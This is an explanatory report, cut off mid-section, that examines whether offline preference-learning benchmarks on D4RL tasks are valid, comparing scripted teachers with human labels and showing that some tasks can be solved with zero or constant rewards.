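# Validity of offline preference-learning benchmarks: scripted teachers, D4RL tasks and human labels

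## How an offline preference benchmark is built and scored

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in an environment, to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is a number the agent receives at every time step, and its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Ordinarily the agent improves by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it must learn only from a fixed dataset of behaviour recorded from another policy. The usual motivating cases are robots, cars and hospitals, where a bad exploratory action can break something or hurt someone.

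Preference learning also does without a given reward function, since for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. They showed people pairs of short clips, asked which was better, and trained on the answers, while the agent kept producing new behaviour to compare. Offline preference learning works under both restrictions, with a fixed dataset and a fixed set of comparisons between clips from it.

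Testing such a method requires generating comparisons and scoring the learned policy. Most published experiments use the same hand-written reward function for both, and this overlap is the first source of doubt about these benchmarks.

### D4RL and its dataset names

The recorded behaviour usually comes from the *D4RL* collection (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020). Each dataset comes with a simulator, in which researchers run the finished policy, and a hand-written reward function, called the task reward. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) still calls D4RL the default benchmark for offline reinforcement learning.

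A dataset's name gives the robot or scene, then the origin of the data. Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs) and HalfCheetah are simulated robots that run in two dimensions. For Hopper and Walker2d, the task reward is forward speed plus a survival bonus, minus a penalty for effort. To make the "medium" data, Fu and colleagues trained a policy online, stopped early, and recorded a million steps of its behaviour. "Medium-replay" contains everything the training run stored up to that level, including clumsy early attempts. "Medium-expert" mixes equal parts of expert and weaker behaviour.

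AntMaze puts a four-legged robot in a maze, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Many of the recorded trips don't lead to the test goal, so a good policy has to join pieces of different trips, which Fu and colleagues call stitching. Adroit is a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom that twirls a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball. In Kitchen, a robot arm has to put a microwave, a kettle, a light and a cabinet in the right state.

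| Dataset | What it holds | Time steps |
|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | Runs of one half-trained policy | 1,000,000 |
| hopper-medium-replay | The training history up to the medium level | 200,920 |
| hopper-medium-expert | Half expert runs, half weaker ones | 2,000,000 |
| antmaze-medium-play | Trips between hand-picked places | 1,000,000 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | Trips from random starts to random goals | 1,000,000 |
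| pen-human | 25 human demonstrations | 5,000 |
| pen-cloned | Demonstrations mixed half and half with runs of a policy that imitates them | 500,000 |
| kitchen-complete | Demonstrations of the whole task in order | 3,680 |
| kitchen-mixed | Demonstrations of subtasks, never the whole task | 136,950 |

### Segments, labels and the Bradley–Terry model

Labellers compare pairs of short segments cut from longer recordings, often 100 or 200 time steps each. Later papers have repeatedly reused one set of human labels from *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023). Its segments are 100 steps long and play as three-second clips. Kim, Park and colleagues did the labelling themselves, with 100 pairs for each medium-expert dataset, 500 for each medium-replay dataset and 1,000 for each large maze. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) and *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient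 Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both train on these labels.

A hundred pairs cover at most 1% of hopper-medium-expert (20,000 of its two million steps), so a method has to generalize from those labels to the rest of the dataset.

Call the two segments $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$. The label $y$ is 1 if $\sigma^1$ is better, 0 if $\sigma^0$ is better, and 0.5 for a tie. To get from labels to a reward function, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each step in a segment has some reward $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$, which depends on the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$, and that the labeller's choice depends on the totals:

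$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^0, a_t^0)\right)}$$

If $R^1$ and $R^0$ are the two totals, this becomes $1/(1+\exp(-(R^1-R^0)))$, which depends only on their difference. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

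Training then adjusts $\hat r$ to make the observed labels probable, by minimizing the cross-entropy loss over the set of labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-y)\log P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) + y\log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0)\right]$$

Adding the same constant to the reward of every step raises both segments' totals by the same amount, because the segments have equal length, so no probability changes. The labels therefore cannot determine whether the average reward per step is positive or negative. Researchers set the reward's overall level by convention when they rescale the learned reward before use.

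### From labels to a policy in two stages

The standard method first learns a reward and then learns a policy from it. Most comparisons use it as the reward-model baseline. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) presents it as an algorithm, and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the typical pipeline.

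The first step is to fit $\hat r$ to the labels. The simplest $\hat r$ is a Markovian reward model (MR), a small neural network that scores each state and action without using earlier ones. Kim and colleagues used two layers of 256 units. The fit can be poor when there are few labels. Yang and colleagues plotted the fitted rewards against the true ones on two walking-robot tasks and found that the fitted values bunched in the middle of the range.

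Next, the researcher uses $\hat r$ to assign a predicted reward to every step in the dataset, labelled or not. Kim and colleagues rescale these rewards by the gap between the best and worst trajectories in the dataset, which they say makes the next stage more stable.

An ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm can now be trained on the relabelled dataset. Most of these comparisons use Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), which addresses a weakness of classic Q-learning. Classic Q-learning estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$ (with later rewards discounted). Its update rule uses the highest $Q$ over all actions in the next state, but the dataset has no evidence about most of those actions. Some of the network's estimates for them are too high, and taking the maximum selects these overestimates.

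Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid this by never evaluating an action outside the dataset. They train a second network, $V(s)$, with a lopsided squared error:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\right], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

With $\tau = 0.5$ this is the usual squared error, and $V$ settles at the average of the recorded actions. With $\tau = 0.9$ an error on the low side costs nine times as much as an equal error on the high side, so $V$ rises towards the value of the best recorded action. $V$ then replaces the troublesome maximum in the update of $Q$, where $\gamma$ is the discount and $s'$ the next state:

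$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\right]$$

The policy $\pi$ comes last. It learns to copy the recorded actions, with more weight on those that beat the state's value, by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\alpha\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\right)\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

When $\alpha$ is small, the policy is close to plain imitation of the dataset, and it relies more heavily on the estimated values as $\alpha$ grows. Of the three formulas, only the one for $Q$ contains the learned reward, so the labels can affect the policy only through that term. A disappointing final score may come from a bad reward fit, bad rescaling or badly chosen IQL settings, and the score alone is not enough to identify which.

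A reward-model-free method skips fitting a separate reward and the relabelling that follows. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes this as optimizing the policy directly from the preference labels. It adopts contrastive preference learning, which replaces $\hat r$ in the comparison formula with the policy's own probabilities for the recorded actions. Yang and colleagues instead learn a general representation of the environment without any reward, then search it for a single vector that fits the preferences. These methods have no reward network to overfit, but they still depend on the source of the preference labels and on the score used for evaluation.

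### The scripted teacher

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so a researcher who wants to compare six algorithms on a dozen tasks will look for a substitute. Christiano and colleagues used one alongside their human contractors, a "synthetic oracle" that answers every query by looking up which segment earned more task reward. In this report, such a program is a scripted teacher, and its outputs are scripted labels.

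Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, show how it relates to the Bradley–Terry model. They multiply the rewards by a rationality constant $\beta$. With $R^1$ and $R^0$ now standing for totals of task reward,

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0;\beta) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\,(R^1-R^0)\right)}$$

At $\beta = 0$ the answer is a coin toss. As $\beta$ grows the curve steepens, and in the limit of infinite $\beta$ it is a step: the segment with the higher total wins every time. That limit is the deterministic scripted teacher. (Lee and colleagues also build teachers with deliberate faults, such as random mistakes or a short memory.)

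Suppose $\sigma^1$ has a total of 3.0 and $\sigma^0$ a total of 2.0. Under Bradley–Terry with $\beta = 1$, the chance of choosing $\sigma^1$ is $e^3/(e^3+e^2) = 20.1/27.5$, or about 73%. With $\beta = 5$ it is 99.3%, and with the scripted teacher it is 100%. The scripted teacher's choice depends only on which total is higher, so it would also choose 2.01 over 2.00 with certainty, although Bradley–Terry would make that nearly a toss-up.

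If both segments come from Walker2d, $\sigma^1$ might show the robot sprinting and then pitching forward in the last few frames, while $\sigma^0$ shows it walking steadily and more slowly. The sprint still has the higher total reward, because the fall barely lowers the reward within the clip, and the reward the robot loses by falling would have come after the last frame. A person who watches both clips sees that the sprinting robot is about to hit the ground and may well choose the steady walk. Kim and colleagues told their labellers to mark down a walker that is about to fall, even if it covered more ground. They also print a real pair from a large maze in which the scripted teacher chose the ant nearer the goal and the human labeller chose the other, because the nearer ant had flipped over.

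The two labels change $\hat r$ in opposite directions during training. If $\hat r$ equaled the task reward, the scripted label in the Walker2d example would contribute a loss of 0.31 and the person's label a loss of 1.31, so training on the person's label would move $\hat r$ away from the task reward.

When a person's label differs from the scripted teacher's, whether she has made a mistake depends on what she wanted. She may care about something the task reward leaves out, such as a natural gait. Or she may want what the task reward measures, long distances at low effort, but also consider what would happen after the clip ends. In that case her label is the better guide to the task reward over a whole episode, because the scripted teacher counts only the reward within the clip.

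### The normalized score, and who does the grading

When training ends, researchers run the policy in the simulator and add up the task reward it collects. Raw totals differ wildly between tasks, so Fu and colleagues put them on a common scale:

$$\text{normalized score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}$$

D4RL normalizes scores so that 0 is the average return of an agent that acts at random and 100 is the return of an expert. In the D4RL paper's tests, a policy that imitated the hopper-medium data had a return of 923.5, compared with the expert's 3,234.3, for a normalized score of 29.0. The expert differs by task. For the running robots, it is an agent trained online with full access to the reward. For Adroit, it is a policy that started from human demonstrations and then improved through reinforcement learning. For AntMaze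 and Kitchen, D4RL instead uses an estimate of the best possible score. Scores above 100 are common because the expert score is not an upper limit.

Scores from different versions of the data are not always comparable. Younis and colleagues rebuilt D4RL on maintained software, and the new maze data come from a different maze implementation. IQL with the task reward scored 73.9 on antmaze-medium-play in the experiments of Kim and colleagues but 41.3 on the rebuilt version, even though Younis and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which favors higher scores. Their separate, newly recorded Walker2d collection uses an expert that earns 1.49 times as much reward as D4RL's, so a score of 100 there means a faster robot.

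The larger difficulty is in the numerator, which measures the same task reward that generated the scripted labels. This is coherent for scripted labels, and Lee and colleagues give it as a reason to use them, because knowing the true objective lets them measure progress exactly and run experiments quickly. Christiano and colleagues make the same argument but state its condition explicitly, that if a reward function generated the preferences, a good agent should earn a lot of that reward.

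With human labels, the condition may not hold, but the scoring stays the same. If the labeller in the Walker2d pair preferred the steady walk for its own sake, and the policy learned to walk steadily and slowly, the policy did what she asked but its score goes down. Measured against the task reward, her label counts as an error. Christiano and colleagues point out an exception. Human feedback sometimes works better than the true reward, because people give credit for progress earlier or more helpfully than the hand-written function does. Labels that depart from the task reward in this way can raise the score, but only by leading the policy to more task reward in the end.

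Kim and colleagues graded policies trained on human labels this way, and justify it on the grounds that their labellers were experts who knew the robots and the tasks. This is a fair answer to the worry that labellers misunderstood the task, but a weaker one to the worry that they understood it and wanted something different. Christiano and colleagues note that people have to judge the behaviour themselves when no reward function exists, which is where preference learning would be useful in practice.

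The task reward can also enter when researchers tune an algorithm's settings. Fu and colleagues object to the habit of choosing settings by trying them out in the simulator, since someone with only a dataset could not do this, and they set aside separate tasks for tuning. The objection is stronger in preference learning, because every trial run scored in the simulator uses the reward function that the method is supposed to do without.

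### Three questions of validity

Suppose a paper reports that a new method outperforms the reward-model baseline on D4RL with scripted labels. Whether it would still do so with human labellers depends on three separate factors.

To test whether a task needs a learned reward at all, Shin and colleagues replaced every reward in the dataset with zero, or with one constant, and trained as before. Where the resulting policy does about as well as one trained on the true reward, a high score is weak evidence about the quality of the labels or of the method that learned from them, and better labels will not make the task a better test. Yang and colleagues moved their main experiments off D4RL for a related reason.

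Label agreement, the share of segment pairs on which two labellers give the same answer, is the direct measure of how closely scripted labels resemble human ones. Calculating it requires human and scripted labels for the same pairs, which few datasets offer. The percentage also doesn't show whether the disagreements are random or systematic. Random disagreements tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but systematic ones, such as disagreements that all concern falling robots, lead the reward model to learn a different task.

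Low agreement between scripted and human labels does not show whether the ranking of methods would change, because every method could lose equally. Results for one method don't show this either. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that its own method's score fell from 108.1 with scripted labels to 90.8 with human labels on walker2d-medium-expert, and rose from 105.7 to 109.3 on hopper-medium-expert, but these results don't show how other methods' scores would have changed.

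Kim and colleagues tested several reward models with both scripted and human labels. Averaged over four Hopper and Walker2d datasets, a recurrent network scored 85.6 with scripted labels, their own transformer 80.1 and the MR 79.6. With human labels, the transformer scored 83.7, the recurrent network 71.0 and the MR 62.4. The transformer's lead over the MR therefore grew from half a point to 21 points. Most of the MR's fall comes from a single dataset, hopper-medium-replay, where its score dropped from 62.8 to 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30 across eight runs. A spread that wide could reflect the human labels or a baseline that was already fragile.

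## D4RL tasks that can be solved with a zero or constant reward

Shin and colleagues tested whether tasks need a learned reward, using 17 D4RL datasets. They trained offline algorithms on each dataset three times: with the task reward, with every reward set to zero, and with every reward set to the dataset's average. The zero and average rewards carry no information about which behaviour is better. The test needs no preference labels.

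The main results come from Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR), a 2019 algorithm whose policy step resembles IQL's. It copies the recorded actions, and gives an action more weight when the return that followed it in the recording beats the average for that state. Shin and colleagues averaged three runs per setting and summarized each dataset with a degradation percentage:

$$\text{degradation} = 100 \times \frac{\max\left(G - \max(A, Z, U),\, 0\right)}{G - \min(A, Z, U)}$$

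$G$ is the return after training with the task reward, $A$ with the average reward and $Z$ with zero reward, and $U$ is the return of an untrained, random policy. The numerator is the task reward's gain over the best uninformative option, and the denominator is its gain over the worst.

In maze2d-medium, a ball has to roll to a target in a maze. The task reward gives a return of 134.6. The best uninformative option, the random policy, gives 44.8, and the worst, the average reward, gives 30.5. The degradation is the task reward's margin over the best option divided by its margin over the worst, which is 89.8/104.1, or 86.3%. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, the degradation is 203.5/4,424.0, or 4.6%. On hopper-medium-replay, the average reward beat the task reward, so the numerator is zero and the degradation is 0%.

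| Dataset (AWR) | Degradation | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 87.3% | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 |
| maze2d-medium | 86.3% | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 |
| flow-merge-random | 57.7% | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 160.3 |
| kitchen-complete | 25.0% | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| halfcheetah-random | 20.0% | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 |
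| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 11.4% | −285.8 | 560.5 | 401.7 | 669.9 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 4.6% | −285.8 | 3,830.2 | 3,934.7 | 4,138.2 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 0.0% | 18.3 | 954.6 | 1,127.4 | 1,045.6 |
| hopper-expert | 0.0% | 18.3 | 427.6 | 617.2 | 571.7 |

Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20% and kept five tasks for their main experiments: maze2d-umaze, maze2d-medium, flow-merge-random (a simulation of traffic merging onto a highway), kitchen-complete and halfcheetah-random.

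They also trained reward models on scripted labels for 16 of the 17 datasets, using five ways of choosing which pairs to label. On a scale where the random policy scores 0 and the task reward 100, the five methods scored between 44.4 and 86.4 on maze2d-medium. On hopper-medium-replay they scored between 94.6 and 103.5, so a comparison on that dataset alone would suggest that all five work, but the constant reward in the table would score 108 there.

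### Why a constant reward can be enough

If every reward is zero, every return and value estimate is zero. AWR then gives each recorded action the weight $\exp(0) = 1$, which reduces it to behavioural cloning, the imitation of a dataset. IQL also reduces to behavioural cloning, because $Q$ and $V$ both converge to zero and the weights in its policy step become equal. The zero-reward score therefore mostly reflects the quality of the recorded behaviour.

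A nonzero constant reward can do better than imitation on Hopper because the recordings stop when the robot falls. Suppose the reward is 1 at every step and the discount is 0.99. A robot with 1,000 steps still to go has a return of almost 100, while one that will fall in 50 steps has a return of 39.5. AWR therefore gives more weight to the actions that kept the robot upright, even though the reward doesn't explicitly penalize falling. Shin and colleagues describe this as information leaking through the terminal state. Their results fit this explanation, since the average reward beat zero on all five Hopper datasets. HalfCheetah doesn't have this leak because its episodes always run to full length.

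### Low returns and other algorithms

Several of the returns in the table are too low to support the conclusion. D4RL's expert return is 3,234.3 for Hopper and 12,135.0 for HalfCheetah. With the task reward, AWR reached 571.7 on hopper-expert, or 18% of the expert's return, and 467.8 on halfcheetah-expert, or 4%. Both datasets contain only expert behaviour, so simple imitation should come close to 100%. Mixing expert data into halfcheetah-medium cut AWR's return from 4,096.0 to 669.9. Training evidently failed in these cases whichever reward it used, so a low degradation figure only shows that it failed about equally with each reward. The rows without expert data look more reliable. For instance, AWR's 1,152.1 on hopper-medium is close to the 1,149.5 in D4RL's own tests.

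Shin and colleagues' claim that expert data makes a reward unnecessary does hold for a different algorithm, BEAR, which restricts the policy to actions like the recorded ones. On halfcheetah-expert, BEAR scored 11,329.1 with the task reward, 11,268.9 with a constant reward equal to the average, and 10,627.6 with zero reward.

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data, degraded more than AWR without the task reward on two datasets. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, CQL's return was 5,602.9 with the task reward, 1,145.4 with the average reward and −512.2 with zero reward. By the formula above, that is a degradation of 73%, compared with under 5% for AWR. On hopper-medium-replay, CQL's degradation was 21% and AWR's was zero. (In the appendix that reports the CQL results, the denominator is the task-reward return alone, which gives 79.6% and 20.7%.)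 The percentage therefore depends on both the dataset and the algorithm. A weak algorithm can make a dataset look as though it needs no reward because the algorithm can't exploit a good reward.

The choice of the five tasks is also less certain than the cutoff suggests. In *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, an earlier workshop version with the same returns, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) calculated degradation by dividing by the task-reward return and used a threshold of 25%. That put halfcheetah-random at 539%. Under the later formula it is 59.3/296.8, which is just below 20% before rounding. The AWR policy behind it has a return of 11, compared with 12,135 for an expert. The CQL results are a better reason to keep this dataset, with returns of 3,140.7 for the task reward and −158.5 for zero reward. The published returns for kitchen-complete and kitchen-partial are identical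 to one decimal place, yet their degradation figures are 25% and 0%. The two mazes and the traffic task are the clear cases under AWR.

### Pessimism and the survival instinct

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) ran a larger version of the experiment with stronger algorithms. They tested three wrong rewards: zero, a random number between 0 and 1 for each recorded step, and the negative of the task reward. They trained five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets, with ten runs per setting and 50 test episodes per run. The table gives normalized scores for IQL and for ATAC, which evaluates a policy using a deliberately low estimate of its value.

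| Dataset | Imitation | Algorithm | Task reward | Zero | Random | Negated | Task reward, falls removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 53.3 | ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 88.1 |
| | | IQL | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 | 43.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 99.4 |
| | | IQL | 61.0 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 53.6 | ATAC | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 | 98.9 |
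| | | IQL | 109.2 | 52.8 | 60.5 | 94.5 | 77.9 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 19.3 | ATAC | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 | 80.2 |
| | | IQL | 57.7 | 15.5 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 103.0 | ATAC | 105.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 | 108.9 |
| | | IQL | 111.0 | 106.2 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 28.0 |

On hopper-medium, ATAC did better with each of the wrong rewards than with the right one, and far better than imitation. The robot stayed upright and moved forward even when trained with a reward that penalized both.

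The explanation starts from pessimism. An offline algorithm cannot find out what happens after an action that nobody recorded, so most of them assume the worst and avoid it. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm trained on a wrong reward $\tilde r$ approximately solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le 0$$

$V_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ is the policy's expected discounted total of the wrong reward. The cost $c$ is 1 for any state and action that the data do not cover and 0 otherwise, so only a policy that never leaves the data satisfies the constraint. The paper calls this tendency to stay inside the data over the long run the survival instinct. The proof covers ATAC and several similar algorithms but not IQL, although IQL sometimes behaves the same way in the experiments.

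Staying inside the data is useful only if the data favour good behaviour, as they do in Hopper. A recording ends when the robot falls, so a policy can remain among recorded states for a long time only by keeping its balance. In hopper-medium, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length. Imitation picks a plausible action at each step without accounting for whether it leads to a fall later, and its robot lasted 540 steps on average. With ATAC trained on zero reward, the robot lasted 999.7 of a possible 1,000 steps.

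This account also predicts that a wrong reward should lower scores on medium-replay data and in HalfCheetah. Medium-replay data come from many policies, good and bad, so an agent can stay within the data in many ways and needs the reward to choose among them. ATAC's score on hopper-medium-replay fell from 101.5 to 65.7 with zero reward. That would be a 35% drop by Shin and colleagues' formula, compared with the 0% they found with AWR. HalfCheetah recordings all have the same length, so survival favours no particular behaviour. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, ATAC scored 91.5 with the task reward and between 41.0 and 46.4 with the wrong ones.

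Li and colleagues propose a measure of their own for this bias in the data. With $J$ for the score under each wrong reward and $\hat J^\star$ for an estimate of the best possible score, it is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\hat J^\star}{\max\left(\hat J^\star - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\, 0\right)}$$

If 100 is the best possible score, ATAC's results give 100/8.5, or about 12, for hopper-medium and 100/51.9, or about 2, for hopper-medium-replay. A high value means that the score drops little even with the worst of the three rewards. Like the degradation percentage, the value depends on the algorithm.

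For preference learning, the medium-expert datasets are the most worrying. On walker2d-medium-expert, IQL scored 106.2 with no reward information, and simple imitation scored 103.0. The video-based method from the previous section scored 108.1 there with scripted labels. The comparison is rough because the implementations differ, but a score like that is little evidence that a method has learned anything from its labels. On hopper-medium-expert, IQL reached 94.5 with the negated reward, which matches a scripted teacher whose answers are all wrong.

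Li and colleagues chose up to two settings per algorithm separately for each dataset and each reward, using the true task score. Someone who had only the wrong reward could not have done this, so the wrong-reward scores are somewhat inflated. Before training on wrong rewards, they also deleted the steps in which Hopper or Walker2d falls, because a robot lying on the ground would otherwise count as staying inside the data. The last column of the table shows the effect of this deletion alone. ATAC's scores barely change, but IQL with the correct reward drops from 61.0 to 6.1 on hopper-medium-replay. Li and colleagues suspect that IQL's value estimates become unstable without the signal that an episode has ended.

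### How a learned reward can do worse than a constant one

A bad reward still did worse than a zero reward on hopper-medium-replay, where the Markovian reward model trained on Kim and colleagues' human labels collapsed to a score of 11.6. With the falls deleted in every case, IQL scored 16.5 with zero reward, 3.5 with the negated reward and 1.5 with random numbers. The robot trained on random numbers fell after 22 steps on average, compared with 223 for zero reward.

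The reason is the exponential weight in IQL's policy step. With a constant reward and no early endings, all recorded actions have about the same estimated advantage, so the policy copies all of them. An erroneous reward makes some actions look better than others. With $\alpha = 3$, one of the two values that Li and colleagues tried, an action whose advantage is overestimated by 1 gets $e^3 \approx 20$ times the weight it should have. The policy then copies the small part of the dataset whose advantages are overestimated. This does limited damage in hopper-medium, because all the behaviour comes from one half-trained policy. Hopper-medium-replay also contains clumsy attempts from early in training, and an erroneous reward can make the policy copy those.

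The overall level of the reward, which preference labels don't determine, can also change what the robot learns. In the example with a discount of 0.99, changing the reward from 1 to −1 per step reverses the order of the two returns. Surviving 1,000 steps is then worth about −100, and falling after 50 steps is worth −39.5. Any algorithm that treats a fall as the end of the episode would learn to fall as soon as possible. Even if a reward model ranks every pair correctly, the robot could still learn to fall if the researcher's rescaling leaves the average reward below zero.

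Li and colleagues' wrong rewards are artificial, and a reward fitted to mostly correct labels should be closer to the true reward than random numbers are. Shin and colleagues tested learned rewards. When they used error-free scripted labels on a Hopper dataset, AWR retained 69% to 91% of the performance it had with the task reward, depending on how they chose the pairs, and CQL retained 18% to 42%. A learned reward can therefore greatly reduce performance in Hopper even when the labels contain no mistakes.

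The collapse to 11.6 still has more than one possible cause. IQL scored 6.1 on the same dataset with a correct reward once the falls were missing, so unstable training can cause a failure that large even when the labels are correct.

### Tasks that the data do not already solve

Shin and colleagues also built new tasks in which the desired behaviour is absent or rare in the recordings. The first is the medium maze with a forbidden region in the middle. After 25 comparisons, the policy took a longer way round to the target.

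For the second group, they used an open maze without inner walls and recordings of a robot moving between random points. They taught the robot to circle the area in either direction, to trace a "2" or a "Z", and to stay near the top. No recording contains a complete circle, so the policy has to join pieces of different trips. One of the researchers labelled the comparisons for counter-clockwise circling. They demonstrate success with plotted paths, which are convincing evidence that a method can produce a circle but can't be used to rank two methods that both do.

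The third group uses CartPole, a cart on a track with a pole hinged to it. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random episodes. They removed the usual rule that an episode ends when the pole tips over, so every episode lasts 200 steps and its length carries no information. They trained three policies on this dataset and counted the steps on which each did what the supervisor preferred.

| Behaviour | Average steps in the data (of 200) | Average steps by the trained policy |
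|---|---|---|
| Balance the pole | 23.1 | 111.4 |
| Spin it clockwise | 71.4 | 128.2 |
| Spin it counter-clockwise | 72.1 | 190.4 |

In the windmill tasks, the same data produced policies that spin in opposite directions. A constant reward could not produce both, so the preferences must have determined the direction. D4RL's running tasks lack this control because each has only one goal, and nearly all of their recorded behaviour, apart from the random datasets, already works towards it.

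A benchmark that replaces D4RL can also be solvable with a wrong reward if its episodes end on success. Li and colleagues tested 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and ended each episode when the arm succeeded. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with a zero reward and 92% with the negated reward, while imitation succeeded 58% of the time. Li and colleagues point out that the original Meta-World does not end episodes on success, and that its data would not generally have this bias.

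The number of labels also matters. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes D4RL because agents can succeed on it with wrong rewards. It also objects that researchers had tested the earlier replacement datasets with at most 100 preferences. Its experiments use 500, 1,000 or more.

### The six-person pilot study

Shin and colleagues tried human labels on the medium maze, one of the tasks where the reward clearly matters. Six people each compared 100 pairs to teach the ball to reach a given target. The study used the dense-reward version of the maze, where the reward at every step depends on the ball's distance from the target.

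From the pooled 600 answers, the method chose 15 on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. The resulting policy scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 with the task reward. On a scale where the random policy scores 0 and the policy trained with the task reward scores 100, that is 86.6, almost the same as the 86.4 from 15 scripted labels. When the method used one person's answers at a time, the average score was 117.3 on the original scale. All six participants also successfully taught the circling behaviour in the open maze.

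This is good evidence that people can supply usable labels for a simple task. But the case is favourable because a ball in a maze is easy to judge from above, and the participants were aiming at the same target that the task reward uses, so they had no reason to want anything the reward leaves out.

With scripted labels, choosing pairs by disagreement scored well above choosing them at random (86.4 against 71.6), but this lead disappeared with human labels. With the pooled human labels, the original scores were 122.6 for disagreement and 122.5 for random choice, and with individual participants random choice was slightly ahead, at 119.8 against 117.3. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the small pools. In the scripted experiment, the method could search the whole dataset for informative pairs, but here it had only 100 or 600 answers to choose from. The lead may have disappeared because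 the pools were small rather than because the labels were human, but the study has no scripted run with equally small pools to settle this.

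## The Preference Transformer labels, made by the paper's authors

Shin and colleagues' six participants judged a ball rolling through a maze. Later papers have more often used the human labels that Kim and colleagues released with *Preference Transformer*. The clips show robots walking, hopping and falling over, and Kim and colleagues labelled them themselves. Because these are expert labels, a good result with them doesn't show how a method would do with labels from recruited workers.

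### How the authors labelled the clips

For each pair of clips, the labeller chose the one that did more to achieve the robot's objective, or a neutral option if she couldn't decide. Besides the medium-expert, medium-replay and large-maze comparisons, the dataset has 100 comparisons for each medium maze. It also covers a simulated robot arm that lifts a cube or puts a can in a bin. For the arm, it has 100 comparisons of clips steered by one skilled operator and 500 of clips steered by six operators of mixed skill.

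The written criteria rank quality of movement above distance covered. An ant should reach the goal quickly without wandering or falling, and one that has fallen or is heading away from the goal should rank lower even if it is closer. A hopper that lands unsteadily, or a walker that slips or uses only one leg, should also rank lower even if it travelled further. Distance decides the label only when the two clips are otherwise nearly tied.

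The reported labelling times are odd. Kim and colleagues write that the large mazes and the medium-expert datasets took between one and two hours, and everything else at most ten minutes. For 1,000 maze comparisons, that is a plausible 4 to 7 seconds each. But the 500 medium-replay comparisons would have taken at most 1.2 seconds each, less than half the length of one three-second clip, while the 100 medium-expert comparisons would have taken 36 to 72 seconds each. Swapping the medium-replay and medium-expert times would make both reasonable, though the 500 robot-arm comparisons would still be too fast. The reported times therefore don't show how carefully the authors watched the clips.

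Kim and colleagues explain their choice of labellers in an ethics statement. They argue that control tasks need feedback from people who know the domain, that training labellers takes substantial effort, and that answers from platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk can be noisy. They left crowdsourced labels to future work, and *Uni-RLHF* (2024) later provided some.

The Preference Transformer paper states who gave the labels, but descriptions elsewhere tend to omit this. The project page of Kim and colleagues mentions only "real human preferences". *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used the same labels, and the notes to its code describe them only as human-labelled.

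### A reward that depends on history

Kim and colleagues doubted that people judge clips one step at a time, as the Markovian reward model (MR) assumes. A labeller watches a clip from beginning to end, so early events can affect how she judges later ones, and a striking moment such as a fall may matter more than many ordinary steps.

Their Preference Transformer gives each step a reward $\hat r_t$ that depends on everything in the clip up to that step, and a weight $w_t$ that depends on the whole clip. The weighted sum replaces the plain total in the Bradley–Terry formula:

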